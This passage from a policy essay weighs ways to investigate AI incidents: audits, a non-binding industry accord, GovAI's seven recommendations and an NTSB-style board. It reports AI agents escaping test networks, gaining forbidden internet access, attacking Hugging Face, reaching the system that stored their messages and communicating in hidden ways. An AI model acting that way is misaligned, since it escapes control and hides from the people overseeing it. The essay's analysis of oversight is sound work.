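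The Illinois audits will come too late for any incident in 2026. Unlike an investigator, an auditor normally starts from a set of requirements and compares a company's practice with them, so the auditor can miss a danger that the requirements do not mention. NASA could have passed an audit of its rules for accepting damaged O-rings if the auditor had not asked whether the rings should erode at all.

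Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). NPR notes that it is not binding. An auditor under the accord cannot force a company to hand over files, and a company that broke its promise would face criticism but no legal penalty.

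The public has so far learned very little through reporting rules. GovAI observes that people learned of the recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Each of these sources depends on someone being willing to look and to publish.

### Developers that share a contractor

Investigating one company at a time can also miss causes that involve more than one company. In 2026, Meta and Google both had incidents in tests that involved Irregular, a contractor that examines AI models for dangerous hacking skills. This does not prove that the incidents had the same cause or that Irregular was at fault. A developer may give its model more freedom than the contractor expected, or each may assume that the other has blocked the model's internet access.

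Suppose a contractor uses the same template to build test networks for two developers, and the template leaves one connection open. An agent from each company escapes through it. Each developer examines its own agent's records, closes the connection and concludes that the incident was isolated. Each may be unaware of the other's case because the contractor has promised both clients confidentiality. A third client could then run tests on a network built from the same template without being warned.

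Of the three, only the contractor could compare the two cases from its own records. But it also has the most to lose from finding that its template was at fault, and it has a reason not to blame the developers because it needs their business. Before the Amsterdam crash, airlines had similarly mistaken a shared altimeter fault for their own maintenance problems.

A public investigator could ask both developers and the contractor for their records, and ask the contractor which other clients used the same arrangement. California's suit does not do this because it concerns only OpenAI's conduct, and METR could not do it under its agreement with OpenAI. When an incident involves a shared supplier, the power to collect evidence from several companies may be more useful than deeper access to one of them.

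### Proposals for compulsory investigations

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts has proposed a board to investigate AI incidents, and the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, has also made a proposal. GovAI makes seven recommendations for rules that would make incidents known and require someone to act on them. The Hugging Face case suggests what each recommendation could change.

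| GovAI's recommendation | How it bears on the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Report near misses as well as harmful incidents | In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent gain forbidden internet access, weeks before the attack |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could decide whether to admit outsiders, and on what terms |
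| Make it easier to establish whose agent did something | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack four days after Hugging Face announced it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI copied the agents' messages only after agents had gained access to the system that stored them |
| Test a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for candid early reports | California used OpenAI's own count of incidents against it |
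| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | The outside investigators could not assess OpenAI's remedies |

Reporting near misses would produce much more information, but someone would need the time and skill to look for patterns in the reports, and the authority to ask developers about them. The FAA had radar records of thousands of close encounters near Washington but did not act on the danger before the collision there. Preserving data is probably the easiest recommendation to defend, because it costs a developer comparatively little and lets investigators pursue any question they might have later.

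A law requiring an independent investigation must also specify who runs it. If the developer can choose the investigator and negotiate the questions, the result may resemble the 29 July agreement. Congress could instead adapt the NTSB's model for AI.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | California's lawsuit | A board on the NTSB's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The company and the researchers, by agreement | The attorney general | The board, under a legal duty |
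| Who sets the scope | The agreement; OpenAI set the dates | The legal claims, subject to the judge | The board |
| What they can compel | Nothing | Documents and sworn testimony | Documents and sworn testimony |
| What stays confidential | Non-public information that OpenAI redacts | Privileged material, and whatever the judge protects | Trade secrets, with an exception for public safety |
| Who must act on the result | Nobody | The defendants, if the state wins an order | Nobody; recipients can refuse recommendations |

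As the last row shows, GovAI's approach would be stricter than the arrangements for aviation. GovAI would require developers to plan remedies and have someone check that they carry them out. It may be better for an existing regulator to enforce the plan. If the investigators wrote the orders, companies would treat them as a regulator and become more guarded.

### Objections to a permanent board

A government board can itself come under political pressure. The President nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. These rules offer some protection, but in May 2025 the White House dismissed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. A President who could remove the members of an AI board might protect a favoured company or direct an investigation at one he disliked. The NTSB later openly blamed the FAA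 for the Washington collision, so a politically appointed board can still act independently. To limit political pressure, however, a new board would need secure terms of office and its own power to open a case.

AI companies would worry about their trade secrets, as they do with embedded assessors, and a foreign government might try to steal the AI investigation board's files. The NTSB can obtain trade secrets, but by law it can release them to the public only to protect health and safety, and only after the company has had a chance to object. A similar rule would have let investigators examine how OpenAI's training had encouraged hidden communication and publish the general lesson without the details needed to reproduce it. The risk of theft would remain, so the AI investigation board would need secure facilities.

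There are already many inquiries into the July attack. Alabama issued its own subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states has separately demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, when the company had been using it internally. One mistake in a press release proves little, but most state offices cannot be expected to have specialists in AI agents.

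A board with such specialists could establish the facts once, and the states could then concentrate on whether OpenAI broke their laws. Some work would still be duplicated. Congress might keep the board's conclusions out of court, as it largely does for air accidents, so that witnesses could speak to safety investigators with less fear of a lawsuit. Lawyers would then have to commission their own analysis of the same events.

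Legal action may discourage voluntary reporting, and this problem is harder to solve. OpenAI found many of its incidents by searching its own records, and the number of incidents then became one of the most damaging facts in California's complaint. Another developer might conclude that it is safer not to search. A legal duty to report would only partly solve this, because a company cannot report an incident it has never noticed.

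Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and others in aviation can report mistakes, including their own. The FAA does not use a report to punish the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. GovAI's safe harbor is a similar idea, though a company with a large legal department needs less protection than a single pilot does. The protection could cover early reporting but leave a company liable for the harm its agents caused and for anything it concealed. Developers would then have a reason to look for incidents, provided the law also required them to monitor their agents and keep the records.
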